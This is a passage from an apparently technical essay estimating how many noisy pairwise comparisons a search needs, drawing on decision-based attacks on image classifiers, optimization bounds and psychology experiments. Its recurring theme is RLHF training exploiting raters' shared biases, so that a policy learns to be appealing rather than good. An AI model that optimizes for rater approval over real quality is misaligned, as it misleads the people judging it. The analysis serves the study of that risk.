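Chen and colleagues found that their attack became unstable on a classifier that votes over random points near the input, because the binary search could no longer locate the boundary reliably. They fixed this by making the search less precise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treated the problem more generally, arguing that decision-based attacks apply to anything an attacker can query often enough, "in principle, even humans", but that most such attacks fail when a few answers are wrong.

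To show this, they took a handwritten-digit classifier and randomly replaced a share of its labels with others. The table gives the median perturbation on the paper's scale.

| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three queries | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

The Boundary Attack did much worse. With 5% of labels replaced, its median perturbation grew about 34-fold, and taking the majority of three queries didn't help. HopSkipJump's weak point is the binary search, where one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the line and no later step corrects the mistake. If each answer had a 5% chance of being wrong, a search with 15 halvings would contain at least one error 54% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers at each step would reduce the error rate per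 step to 0.7% and the chance of any error in the search to about 10%, but it would triple the number of queries.

PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with one that expects errors. It assumes that along the line from the current image (position 0) to the original (position 1), the probability of the right label is

P(right label at x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + exp(−4s(x − z)))

where z is the position of the boundary, s is how abruptly the probability changes there, and ε is the error rate that remains even far from the boundary. An ordinary classifier has an infinite s and an ε of zero. The attacker lists many possible combinations of z, s and ε, gives them all equal weight, and queries the position where the answer should be most informative about the three values. Each answer then raises the weight of the combinations that predicted it and lowers the weight of the others. A wrong answer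 makes the true combination look less likely but does not rule it out, so later answers can correct the mistake. The search ends when one more query would save less than one probe in the next stage.

By this point the attacker also has an estimate of the noise, and can use it to choose the number of probes. The attacker calculates the cosine C that HopSkipJump would reach on a noiseless classifier, then solves the cosine formula for n:

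n ≈ (d − 1) C² / (a² (1 − C²))

More noise means a smaller a and therefore a larger n. If 10% of answers are wrong at random, a batch of 100 probes grows to 156. The exact batch size seems to matter less than this increase suggests. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplied HopSkipJump's batch sizes by up to five on a noiseless classifier, each round made more progress, but progress per query stayed about the same.

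They also enlarged the probes, by a factor of about 200 for a handwritten digit. If the probability of the right label changes gradually, a tiny probe hardly moves it, and the answer is close to a coin flip, as with a tiny turn of the hearing aid's dial. Before this change, HopSkipJump with repeated queries needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump. With the larger probes it needed far fewer, though still more than PopSkipJump.

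Some developers defend a classifier by adding randomness to it. They switch off random parts of the network, add random noise to each picture, or crop and resize it at random before classifying it. On 500 pictures each from MNIST (the handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, PopSkipJump found perturbations about as small as HopSkipJump found on the same networks without the defense. The randomness meant that finding the errors took more queries, but it didn't make them rarer. At the highest noise levels, one attack could take a million queries, which at 60 seconds each would occupy a rater for about eight working years. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say that the feasibility of such attacks, including attacks on humans, will depend greatly on how noisy the answers are.

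### What a rater's mistakes cost

Suppose each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of everything else. A probe then contributes |z| along the gradient with probability 1 − e and −|z| with probability e, so its average contribution, a, is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The number of probes needed is inversely proportional to a², so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)².

The formula agrees only partly with the digit experiment. It predicts 23% more queries at a 5% error rate and 56% more at 10%, while PopSkipJump's median rose from 14,270 queries to 17,856 (25% more) and 17,931 (26% more). The 56% prediction is probably too high because a random replacement for a wrong label is usually another wrong label, which leaves the yes-or-no answer unchanged.

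We can't measure the raters' error rate e directly without knowing the right answers, but we can estimate it from how often raters agree. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is A = (1 − e)² + e². Then 2A − 1 = (1 − 2e)², so rater errors multiply the number of queries needed by 1/(2A − 1).

Ouyang and colleagues reported agreement of about 73% among their raters. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a lower figure. In that study, 50 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, and their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time. Wu contrasts this with the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the people who made the labels.

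| Who is compared with whom | Agreement | Implied error rate | Increase in probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues' raters, with each other | 72.6% | 16% | 2.2 times |
| Anthropic's researchers, with HH-RLHF labels | 63% | 25% | 3.8 times |
| People recruited online, with HH-RLHF labels | 56.1% | 33% | 8.2 times |

The last figure is the least certain. With 1,000 judgments, the true agreement could easily be anywhere from 53% to 59%, and the increase anywhere from about 5 to 17 times. Near 50%, a small change in agreement changes the increase a lot.

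The calculation also assumes that every comparison is equally hard, which probably overstates the number of probes needed. Under Bradley-Terry noise, raters make most of their mistakes on probes that barely change f, and those probes contribute little to the estimate. If the gaps between each probe and x have a standard deviation of 1, raters would agree about 59% of the time. The agreement formula then gives a 5.8-fold increase in probes, but the actual increase is about 3.7-fold.

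Ordinary disagreement usually multiplies the number of comparisons needed to find a direction by less than ten. For d = 1,000, reaching a cosine of 0.93 would take about 22,000 comparisons at Ouyang and colleagues' level of agreement. That is roughly a tenth of the lowest estimate for the size of their dataset, although their comparisons were spread over 33,000 prompts and did not all probe around one output. The earlier figure of 1,600 repetitions per question was for a search that must establish each answer reliably before moving on. A search that averages its answers can skip that step, so with the same gap of 0.1 it would need about 400 times as many answers as a noiseless search, and larger probes could reduce that number.

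### Whether raters have stable answers

All of this assumes that the rater has a settled view and that the answer occasionally fails to match it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that the settled view exists. They draw on sixty years of survey research, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

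They looked for the same behavior in two datasets where people scored items from 0 to 100, comparing each person's scores for pairs of nearly identical items. In PRISM, a collection of rated conversations with AI models, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, they differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs (36%), though the prompts in a pair were less alike. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to a "Hello" and the AI's friendly greeting in reply. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

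These swings are large, but scores can move without changing any comparison. If someone scores two answers 60 and 70 one week and 30 and 40 the next, the second answer is still rated higher. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than answering the survey questions behind their argument. Their closest evidence on comparisons comes from four pairs of PluriHarms prompts in which they judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In 31 of 392 cases (7.9%), the rater's scores put the two in the wrong order by more than 15 points. An error rate of 7.9% would multiply the number of probes by only 1.4. That factor would be higher if smaller reversals were counted or if the pairs had less obvious answers.

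An opinion that someone makes up on the spot can still be informative. If a rater prefers A to B in three out of four contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues think it is defensible to train on that as a weak preference. For a search, this is an error rate of 25%, which requires four times as many probes as with error-free answers. A rater with no opinion has an error rate of 50%, and the search can't find a direction from their answers, however many it collects.

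Wu tested stability differently. On 4 of each participant's 20 comparisons, the website presented the response they had just rejected as their choice and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 cases. This is less damaging to preference data than it sounds, because the switch came after the choice, and participants, who no longer had the two responses side by side, had to remember which one they had picked. A person can choose for good reasons and forget the details a minute later. A better test would show the same rater the same pair twice, some days apart, but neither Wu nor Ghafouri and colleagues did this.

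Such a test would also help interpret the agreement rates. Suppose every pair divides raters 84% to 16%, and nobody changes their mind. Two raters picked at random would agree 73% of the time. A search that uses a new rater for each probe would need the usual 2.2 times as many queries. Using the same rater throughout would eliminate the noise, but the search would then find that person's approval function, which may differ from the group's.

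### Errors that raters share

The approval function is f = q + b, where q is quality and b is everything else that sways the choice. A bias that raters share is part of b, so the search moves toward that bias as well as toward quality.

For example, suppose that at some output the slopes of q and b are perpendicular, and b's is half as steep. The slope of f is their sum, and its cosine is 0.89 with q's slope and 0.45 with b's. With d = 1,000, an estimate from a hundred noiseless answers has an average cosine of 0.22 with q's slope and 0.11 with b's. Ten thousand answers raise these to 0.83 and 0.42. Random mistakes slow both increases equally. A fifth of the approval gained by a small step comes from b, no matter how many answers went into the estimate.

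Agreement between raters can't reveal a bias they share, because the bias makes them agree more. If 90% of raters prefer the longer of two answers when length adds nothing, two raters will agree 82% of the time, and finding the bias will take only 1.6 times as many queries as it would with noiseless answers. That is fewer queries than it takes to find a quality on which raters agree 73% of the time. Testing the same person twice would not reveal the bias either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly consistent.

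In Wu's experiments, reversing the labels of close pairs changed a reward model's predictions more than reversing the same number of labels at random. Reversing 10% of HH-RLHF's training labels at random lowered a small reward model's accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% reversed at random, the model disagreed with one trained on the original labels on 20% of test pairs. When Wu instead reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins, where the better response was least clear, the disagreement rose to 40%, close to the 44% from reversing half of all labels at random.

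Wu concludes that mistakes on ambiguous pairs are especially harmful. However, the experiment reversed every one of those pairs, while unsure raters would get only about half of them wrong, so the reversals are closer to a shared error than to guessing. The consistency of these reversals doesn't fully explain the harm, because reversing the 30% of pairs with the largest margins produced only 23% disagreement.

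Inconsistent raters may also err in a common direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and leaving out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is not just symmetric noise. But part of the 13-point gap could come from the scale, because someone who scores almost everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent.

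A "no preference" button would remove some of the random error. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar "unknown" label for inputs a classifier is uncertain about, which would make the boundary harder for decision-based attacks to use. Raters could report a tie instead of guessing, so a search would have to use larger probes. This would not reduce a bias that raters hold with confidence, because they would have no reason to press the button.

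The balance between q and b also changes during a search. When quality reaches a local maximum, the slope of q is zero, so the slope of f comes entirely from b. The search then raises approval while lowering quality, and it stops only where a further step would lose as much in q as it gains in b.

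## How many comparisons optimization needs: the bounds of Jamieson, Nowak and Recht

Finding a direction that raises approval is one step of a search, which may take many steps before approval stops rising. Jamieson and colleagues worked out how the total number of comparisons needed grows with the number of variables and the desired accuracy. They had human subjects in mind, such as someone choosing between lenses at an optician's, so they allowed for wrong answers.

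Jamieson, Nowak and Recht proved upper bounds on the number of comparisons a particular method needs, and lower bounds on the number any possible method needs. The lower bounds matter more for exploitation, because they appear to limit how much any training algorithm could exploit a rater.

### The comparison oracle

A comparison oracle is a source that reports, possibly with errors, which of two points has the better value of a hidden function f. In the 2012 model, the answer is correct with probability at least

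1/2 + min(δ₀, μ|f(y) − f(x)|^(κ−1))

The constant μ sets how fast reliability rises with the gap, and δ₀ caps the guaranteed advantage over a coin flip. The exponent matters most because it determines how much of that advantage remains when two points are nearly equal in value.

When κ = 1, the exponent is zero and the formula no longer depends on the gap, so the rater is as reliable on a near tie as on an obvious case. The fixed error rate e in the HopSkipJump calculations was an assumption of this kind.

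With κ = 2, the guaranteed advantage over chance shrinks in proportion to the gap, so answers on close pairs are almost coin flips. Jamieson and colleagues showed that Thurstone's model has κ = 2. For σ = 1.15, the formula guarantees 51.5% correct answers at a gap of 0.1 and 64.9% at a gap of 1, while the model gives 52.5% and 73%. Bradley-Terry choices also have κ = 2, since the probability of a correct answer near a tie is about 1/2 plus a quarter of the gap. Real raters are surely closer to κ = 2 than to κ = 1, because people guess when two answers look equally good.

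### Counts for a function with one peak

The theorems concern strongly convex functions with a limit on how fast the slope can change. Jamieson and colleagues minimize f, so we treat approval as −f. Approval then has a single peak, and in every direction it falls away at least as fast as one parabola and no faster than another. The hearing aid is an example, because its approval was minus the squared distance from the ideal setting.

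Let d be the number of dimensions and T the number of answers. The error is approval at the peak minus approval at the point the search returns. The constants c and c′ don't depend on d or T, and the upper bounds omit logarithmic factors.

| Noise | Lower bound on the error, for any method | Upper bound on the error, for coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 | c exp(−c′T/d) | c exp(−c′√(T/d)) |
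| κ > 1 | c (d/T)^(1/(2(κ−1))) | c d (d/T)^(1/(2(κ−1))) |
| κ = 2 | c √(d/T) | c d √(d/T) |

Solving for T gives the number of comparisons needed to reach an error ε. All constants are set to one in the next table, so only the ratios between entries are meaningful.

| d | ε | κ = 1, lower | κ = 1, upper | κ = 2, lower | κ = 2, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 23 | 53 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
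| 10 | 0.01 | 46 | 212 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2,303 | 5,302 | 100,000 | 100 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 4,605 | 21,208 | 10 million | 10 trillion |

Cutting the error to a tenth takes two to four times as many comparisons when κ = 1, and a hundred times as many when κ = 2. Going from 10 dimensions to 1,000 multiplies the κ = 2 lower bound by a hundred and the upper bound by a million. At a minute per answer, 100,000 comparisons would take one person about 40 working weeks, and 100 billion would take more than 800,000 working years. So for κ = 2, the 2012 bounds leave open whether a search in 1,000 dimensions is practical.

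The upper bounds come from coordinate descent, which changes one number at a time. The method picks a number at random, compares settings that differ only in that number, and discards the part of its range that can't contain the best value. If a hearing-aid dial starts 3 units from its ideal position and every answer is exact, the paper's formula gives at most 34 comparisons to get within 0.1.

When answers are noisy, the method repeats each comparison until one setting is clearly ahead. Near the optimum, this could take a very large number of repetitions, because two settings on opposite sides of it may be equally good or almost so. The method therefore compares three equally spaced settings. A strongly convex function can't have nearly the same value at all three, so at least one pair differs enough for repeated comparisons to show which setting is better.

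The κ = 2 upper bound of d³/ε² follows from this procedure. It runs about d line searches, and each must resolve gaps of about ε/d, which takes about (d/ε)² repetitions. Jamieson and colleagues call this way of repeating questions suboptimal and leave the difference between d and d³ as an open problem.

### Why near ties are expensive

The lower bound comes from an easier problem, in which the searcher already knows that the peak is at one of a finite list of points and only has to find out which. The original problem needs at least as many comparisons as this one.

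Jamieson and colleagues put the candidates at corners of a small d-dimensional cube, choosing at least 2^(d/8) corners so that any two differ in at least d/8 coordinates. For d = 1,000, that is about 4 × 10³⁷ candidates, and naming one takes 125 bits. Every candidate has the same parabola, centred on its own corner.

When the cube is small, the parabolas barely differ inside it. If the largest difference is about g, the rater's answers to any question stay within roughly μg^(κ−1) of an even split, whichever candidate is the true one. The information in such an answer is proportional to the square of that advantage, g^(2(κ−1)). The search needs about d units of information in total, so

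T ≥ constant × d / g^(2(κ−1))

A search that returns the wrong corner has an error of about g, so we can replace g with ε. With κ = 2, this gives d/ε² comparisons. With κ = 1, the exponent is zero, so each answer is equally informative however close the candidates are. A finer grid of candidates then only increases the number of bits needed to identify the right one, and the number of comparisons becomes d log(1/ε).

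In the hearing aid example, the information in each reply falls quickly as the two settings get closer. The wearer is right 64% of the time about a turn from 3 to 2.9, so one reply gives about 0.06 bits if both answers were equally likely beforehand. For a turn from 3 to 2.99, one reply gives about 0.0006 bits.

This proof has a limitation: it confines the search to the cube, which shrinks as T grows. Shamir (2012) pointed this out in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, while studying searches that receive noisy scores. Shamir showed that if f is quadratic and the searcher may ask about points well away from the peak, the error falls as d²/T, which for large T is much faster than √(d/T).

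His trick carries over to comparisons. Suppose one dial is 0.1 above its ideal position and the other is already right. The approval gap between the current setting and the ideal is 0.01, and detecting it at two standard errors takes about 160,000 answers. Suppose we instead compare a setting 2 units above the current one with a setting 2 units below it. These are 2.1 and 1.9 units from the ideal, so approval is −4.41 and −3.61, the gap is 0.8, and about 24 answers show that the dial should go down. This works only because the wearer dislikes a setting that is too high exactly as much as one that is too low by the same amount. With a lopsided approval function, the distant comparison could favor the wrong direction.

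For strongly convex functions that need not be quadratic, Shamir proved that the best possible error after T noisy scores is of order √(d²/T), so reaching error ε takes on the order of d²/ε² queries. Two noisy scores can be turned into a noisy comparison by reporting which is higher. Comparisons with that noise therefore need at least half as many queries as scores do, and Shamir's lower bound applies to them too, up to that factor of two. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, it raises the minimum from 100,000 queries to 100 million, again with constants set to one.

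### What the missing number costs

When κ = 2, comparisons can achieve the same rate in T as noisy scores, even though a comparison gives a single bit and a score gives a number. For noisy scores with standard deviation σ, Jamieson and colleagues proved a lower bound of c√(dσ²/T), which falls with T at the same rate as their bound for comparisons with κ = 2. Their coordinate descent achieves that rate using only comparisons.

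This is less surprising after HopSkipJump, where averaging yes-or-no answers took only 1.57 times as many probes as averaging exact slopes. Keeping only the signs of noisy score differences also takes 1.57 times as many repetitions when the gap between the scores is small compared with the noise. The size of each difference is then mostly noise, so discarding it loses little information.

Comparisons can do nearly as well as scores even without noise. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) studies raters who never make a mistake. Let R be a bound on the starting distance from the peak, L the fastest rate at which the slope can change, and A = LR²/ε. The best methods with exact scores need about d√A queries. Richtárik and Mahran gave a method that needs about d√A exact comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors, and proved that no comparison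 method can do much better when A is between 32 and d². For d = 1,000 and A = 10,000, that is about 100,000 comparisons, while the best earlier comparison methods for such functions needed about a million.

Fast methods normally take longer steps where the slope is steeper, but exact comparisons can't reveal steepness, because rescaling f doesn't change the results. They got around this by using only directions. In each round, their method estimates the uphill direction, searches along it for the best point, and then searches a plane that contains the starting point and the sum of all the directions found so far.

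If comparisons are exact, finding the uphill direction also takes fewer of them than HopSkipJump's averaging does. In *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026) look for d − 1 independent directions along which the rater is indifferent. The uphill direction is the only one at right angles to all of them. This takes about d log(d/ε) comparisons for an angular error ε. With d = 1,000 and an error of 0.01 radians, that is about 17,000 with constants set to one, against nearly 16 million for averaging. But the method requires the rater to judge near ties correctly, which is where human raters are least reliable.

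Optimization does take more queries with comparisons than with scores when the comparisons are noisy and the scores are not. In *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons*, Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi (2026) compared noisy choices with scores whose errors largely cancel when one score is subtracted from another. Their comparison method needs roughly d times as many queries as the best score method, where d is the number of parameters, and more than that when the noise is large relative to the gaps between the options it can compare. They proved that the extra growth with d is unavoidable in that noisier case. When they raised d from 25 to 769 in a simulation, the mean squared size of the comparison-based slope estimates grew 951-fold, almost exactly the square of the increase in d, while that of the score-based estimates grew much more slowly.

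These results imply that optimization needs many comparisons mainly because raters are inconsistent, and that the yes-or-no format adds very few. Asking raters for scores out of 100 would reduce the number of queries only if their scores were more consistent than their choices.

Chayti and colleagues also found a way to estimate the size of a gap. The searcher repeats the same comparison until the answer changes. If x wins k times before its first loss, the searcher records 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, and if x loses k times before its first win, the searcher records minus that sum. Under Bradley-Terry noise, the average of these records is exactly f(x) − f(y). Each record takes three comparisons on average when the outputs are tied, about four at a gap of 1 and about 56 at a gap of 4. The searcher has to know the noise formula, and in the experiments, being unbiased gave the estimate no practical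 advantage over simpler methods.

These results no longer assume a single peak, so the guarantee is weaker. The search ends near a point where approval is almost flat, which might be a minor local peak. Chayti and colleagues trained a 16-parameter controller in simulation to swing up a pendulum. It succeeded in two of three runs with about 400,000 comparisons, and in one of three with 100,000 exact scores. With 66 parameters, neither method succeeded within its query limit.

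Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, analyzed a simpler search that moves a fixed distance after every answer and never repeats a question. They report that the average slope over T steps falls in proportion to 1/√T until it reaches a floor set by the noise, so the search could stall at a point from which approval could still rise. This result needs some caution because the last line of the proof also contains a term proportional to the probe size, which they hold constant as T grows, so there would be a floor even without noise. Their simulations adjust a single parameter, so they don't test how the method behaves in many dimensions.

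### When few directions matter

All these counts grow with d, but for a language model, the parameter count can't be the right value of d. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so with constants set to one, even the weakest κ = 2 bound, d/ε², would require 17.5 trillion comparisons for an error of 0.1. Ouyang and colleagues had at most 1.2 million, and the training still produced a model whose outputs raters clearly preferred.

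The relevant quantity is the effective dimension, the number of independent directions of change that affect the evaluator's answer. If raters respond only to length, tone and a few other features, most changes to the parameters affect their choices only through those features, if at all.

In *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator*, Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2022) showed how a search can benefit from this without knowing in advance which directions matter. Their algorithm, SCOBO, assumes that the gradient is compressible, meaning a few of its d entries account for most of its length. Formally, the entries' absolute values sum to at most √s times the gradient's length, which is true of any gradient with only s nonzero entries.

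SCOBO makes random probes around the current point and asks whether each one is better, as HopSkipJump does. It then looks for the vector g that agrees best with the answers, by maximizing

Σ yᵢ zᵢ·g

where zᵢ is the direction of probe i and yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the answer. If g may be any vector of length one, the solution is HopSkipJump's average, rescaled. SCOBO adds the condition that g must be compressible, and this removes most of the sideways error that the average picks up from irrelevant directions.

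The number of probes per estimate is then proportional to s log(2d/s). For s = 10, this expression is 53 when d = 1,000 and 122 when d is a million. The constant of proportionality can be large. It includes one factor for the rater's error rate and another that grows 16-fold each time we halve the error allowed in the direction. For a complete search, Cai and colleagues proved a bound that is proportional to s/ε^1.5 and also grows only logarithmically with d.

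They proved this only for κ = 1. The proof requires the rater's mistakes to be independent of the probe's direction, and they aren't when reliability depends on the gap. The extension to ordinary human noise is plausible but unproven. Features that matter to people also rarely correspond to single parameters, so the gradient might depend on only ten features and still have millions of nonzero entries. Cai and colleagues mention such functions, which depend on a few combinations of the inputs, but their theorem doesn't cover them.

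Other work also finds that the number of comparisons depends on effective dimension. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) considers a person whose judgment is a weighted sum of d attributes. Learning the weights to within ε takes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons in the worst case, or about 66 for ten attributes and a 1% error if the constant is one. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, studied ranking objects by their distance from an unknown point in d dimensions. With 1,000 objects in five dimensions, identifying one of the possible rankings takes about 100 bits, compared with about 8,500 if the objects could be ranked in any order.

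### Outputs built from parts

Text can't be varied continuously. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting without continuity. Each output is a selection from n elements with hidden weights, and its value is the sum of the weights of the selected elements. The searcher may compare only permitted selections. The paper mentions RLHF among the applications that motivated the study of comparisons, although its own problems come from graph theory and similar fields.

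They proved that about n² exact comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to find the best selection from n optional elements, however complicated the rules about which selections are permitted. With 100 elements, there are up to 2^100, or about 10³⁰, possible outputs, but n² is only 10,000. Including the logarithmic factors, with the constant still set to one, raises the count to about 440,000. If every weight is a whole number between −5 and 5, another of their methods needs about 4,500 comparisons.

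The search needs so few comparisons because one answer determines many others. Suppose a rater prefers a reply with a bulleted list to the same reply without one. If approval is a plain sum of the weights of a reply's features, the list has a positive weight, so adding it improves every other reply by the same amount, and the searcher doesn't need to ask about it again. More generally, the searcher can skip any comparison whose answer follows from adding up earlier ones.

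The result holds only if the rater's answers are exact and the elements do not interact. A joke that improves a casual reply but ruins a condolence letter has no single weight. Adding a weight for every pair of elements would handle this, but it would raise the number of weights from 100 to 5,050 and n² from 10,000 to about 25 million. Cohen-Addad and colleagues also point out that the computation may take exponentially long even when few comparisons are needed. The rater's answers can therefore contain enough information to identify the best output long before anyone can compute it.

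### The guessing bound

A cruder limit needs no assumptions about f at all. Take any search that asks T questions with two possible answers and then produces an output. Run it once with the rater's exact answers and once with coin flips in their place, keeping the search's own random choices the same. Each flip has an even chance of matching what the rater would have answered. All T flips match with probability 2^(−T), and when they do, both runs end with the same output. The coin-flip run therefore reaches any given set of outputs at least 2^(−T) times as often as the real run. In other words,

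P(reaching the set with the rater's answers) ≤ 2^T × P(reaching it with random answers)

Suppose the set contains the outputs that exploit some weakness of the rater, and one in a million runs with random answers reaches it. Since 2^20 is about 1.05 million, the search needs at least 20 comparisons to reach the set every time. With 19, it could succeed at most 52% of the time.

The minimum number of comparisons rises if the rater is noisy. Suppose no answer can be predicted with more than 73% accuracy. Any sequence of T answers then has a probability of at most 0.73^T, compared with 0.5^T for coin flips, so each comparison multiplies the chance of success by at most 1.46. Reaching a one-in-a-million set reliably would take at least 37 comparisons.

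The bound is useful when the rater gives very few answers. A developer who trains two models without any human feedback and releases whichever one the raters prefer has used one bit of feedback. That choice can at most double the chance of releasing a model that exploits the raters. Ten such choices in a row can multiply that chance by at most 1,024.

It offers almost no protection against training on a preference dataset. With 100,000 comparisons, the factor is 2^100,000, a number with more than 30,000 digits. Specifying a text of 1,000 tokens (the word pieces that a language model writes) from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15,600 bits, and 100,000 exact answers can carry more than six times that. Even if the answers are only 73% reliable and carry about 0.16 bits each, they total about 16,000 bits, enough to single out one text of that length.

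A dataset can contain enough bits and still lack the relevant ones. If raters never saw a reply with a fabricated citation, their answers contain little information about how they would react to one, however many answers there are. The guessing bound is also only a minimum. Actual searches need far more comparisons, because those in a real dataset cover many prompts and repeat much of the same information.

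### Raters and text

Jamieson and colleagues' upper bounds depend on the function being smooth and having a single peak. Human approval of text isn't smooth, because deleting the word "not" can turn a correct answer into a dangerous one. It also has more than one peak, since there are usually many good ways to answer a question with worse answers in between, though it may not be meaningful to say that one text lies between two others.

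Part of this objection is weaker than it looks, because the convexity of f doesn't matter when comparisons are exact. Scheinberg and Xiong give three functions of the distance from a point, one convex, one nonconvex and one with a sudden jump. All three rank every pair of points identically, so a search with exact comparisons would take the same path on each. The search does depend on whether the set of points at least as good as a given point has a simple shape. With noisy raters, the difference in value between two points also affects the answers, so the search would no longer behave the same way on all three functions.

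Training also adjusts the probability that a policy writes each text, so the average approval of its outputs can change smoothly even where approval jumps from one text to the next. The average can still have several peaks, though, so the remaining guarantees are of the kind Chayti and colleagues proved, in which a search reaches a stationary point that may not be the global maximum.

The lower bounds transfer better to the new setting. A search that must handle every function in a class that includes the single-peaked functions needs at least as many comparisons in the worst case as a search that handles only single-peaked functions. But the theorem guarantees only that, for any method, there is some approval function in the class, with some noise, on which the method does badly. A particular rater's approval function may be much easier to optimize. For example, if 65% of raters choose the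 longer of two otherwise equal answers, about 40 comparisons are enough to establish that preference at two standard errors, whatever the lower bound is for d = 1,000.

The worst case can require far more comparisons than the typical one. Jamieson and Nowak noted that some arrangements of n objects in two or more dimensions may require at least n − 1 comparisons, so 1,000 objects could require 999 even where 100 bits would identify the ranking. They wrote that worst-case bounds may be "overly pessimistic" and analyzed the average case instead. For someone who wants raters to be hard to exploit, the same bounds are too optimistic, because they make raters look safer than they are.

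The constants weaken the protection further. For κ = 2, Jamieson and colleagues' proof gives a minimum error of

(1/224) × √(0.69d / (2048μ²T))

With Thurstone noise at σ = 1.15, d = 1,000 and T = 100,000, the bound is about 0.00006, compared with 0.1 when the constants were set to one. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht wanted the right growth rate and did not try to make the constants tight, so real searches probably do much worse than 0.00006. But the theorem doesn't rule out a search that gets within 0.0001 of maximum approval after 100,000 comparisons.

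The methods in these theorems also start with no information about f except its general shape. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people like before it receives its first comparison. This should reduce the number of comparisons needed, as substitute networks and stocks of examples do in attacks on classifiers, but none of the lower bounds accounts for it.

Even a tight bound would apply to approval f = q + b as a whole, without separating quality q from bias b. Suppose a hearing-aid wearer likes the sound a little louder than is best for understanding speech. Let x be the volume measured from the best setting for speech, with q = −x² and b = x. Approval is then x − x², which peaks at x = 0.5. A search that moves from x = −3 to x = 0, where quality peaks, gains 12 in approval and 9 in quality. Continuing to x = 0.5 gains the last 0.25 of approval but lowers quality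 by 0.25. When κ = 2, that last stretch also takes the most comparisons, so a shortage of comparisons would protect this wearer from the loss in quality.

It could just as well do the opposite. Suppose quality depends on 1,000 features and bias on ten. Under the d/ε² scaling, with the same noise and accuracy, learning what makes an answer good takes a hundred times as many comparisons as learning what makes it appealing. If a project ran out of comparisons early, its policy would mostly have learned to be appealing.

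## Searches steered by the evaluator's own choices: people and vision-language models

Psychologists have been running comparison-based searches on people since at least 2007. They wanted to learn what someone has in mind when thinking of a giraffe, the color of lavender or a trustworthy face, not to exploit people's judgment. People can't describe such things precisely, and a fixed set of examples covers only a tiny part of the possibilities. So the researchers had a computer vary a stimulus at random and keep the variations people chose.

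### A chain that moves when someone chooses

Sanborn and Griffiths (2007), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, took the procedure from statistics. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples from a probability distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. The computer starts at some point, proposes a random change, and accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends on both points. With a suitable acceptance rule, the share of time the chain spends at each point eventually matches that point's probability. One suitable rule is Barker's:

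p(accept) = p(new) / (p(new) + p(old))

Sanborn and Griffiths had a person decide whether a Markov chain accepts each proposed stimulus. The participant sees the current stimulus and the proposed one, without knowing which is which, and picks the one that belongs to a category, such as fish from a fish farm. The chain moves to the proposed stimulus if the participant picks it and otherwise stays where it is.

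To see why people might follow Barker's rule, let p(x) be the probability that the category produces stimulus x, and g(x) the probability that x comes from some other source. If exactly one of the two stimuli belongs to the category, and neither is favored in advance, Bayes' rule gives

P(x₁ belongs) = p(x₁)g(x₂) / (p(x₁)g(x₂) + p(x₂)g(x₁))

For two similar stimuli, g is nearly the same, so it cancels and leaves p(x₁) / (p(x₁) + p(x₂)). Participants' choices follow this formula, Barker's rule, only under the assumption that they pick each stimulus as often as it is likely to be the right one, which psychologists call probability matching. A participant who always picked the likelier stimulus would not follow the rule.

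Barker's rule is also the Bradley-Terry model in another notation. Dividing the top and bottom by p(new) gives

p(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(log p(new) − log p(old))))

so the approval function f is log p, and the chain visits each stimulus in proportion to exp(f). If a participant chooses more consistently than probability matching implies, f becomes γ log p with γ above 1, and the chain samples p^γ instead of p. The most typical stimulus stays the same, but the chain spends more time near it.

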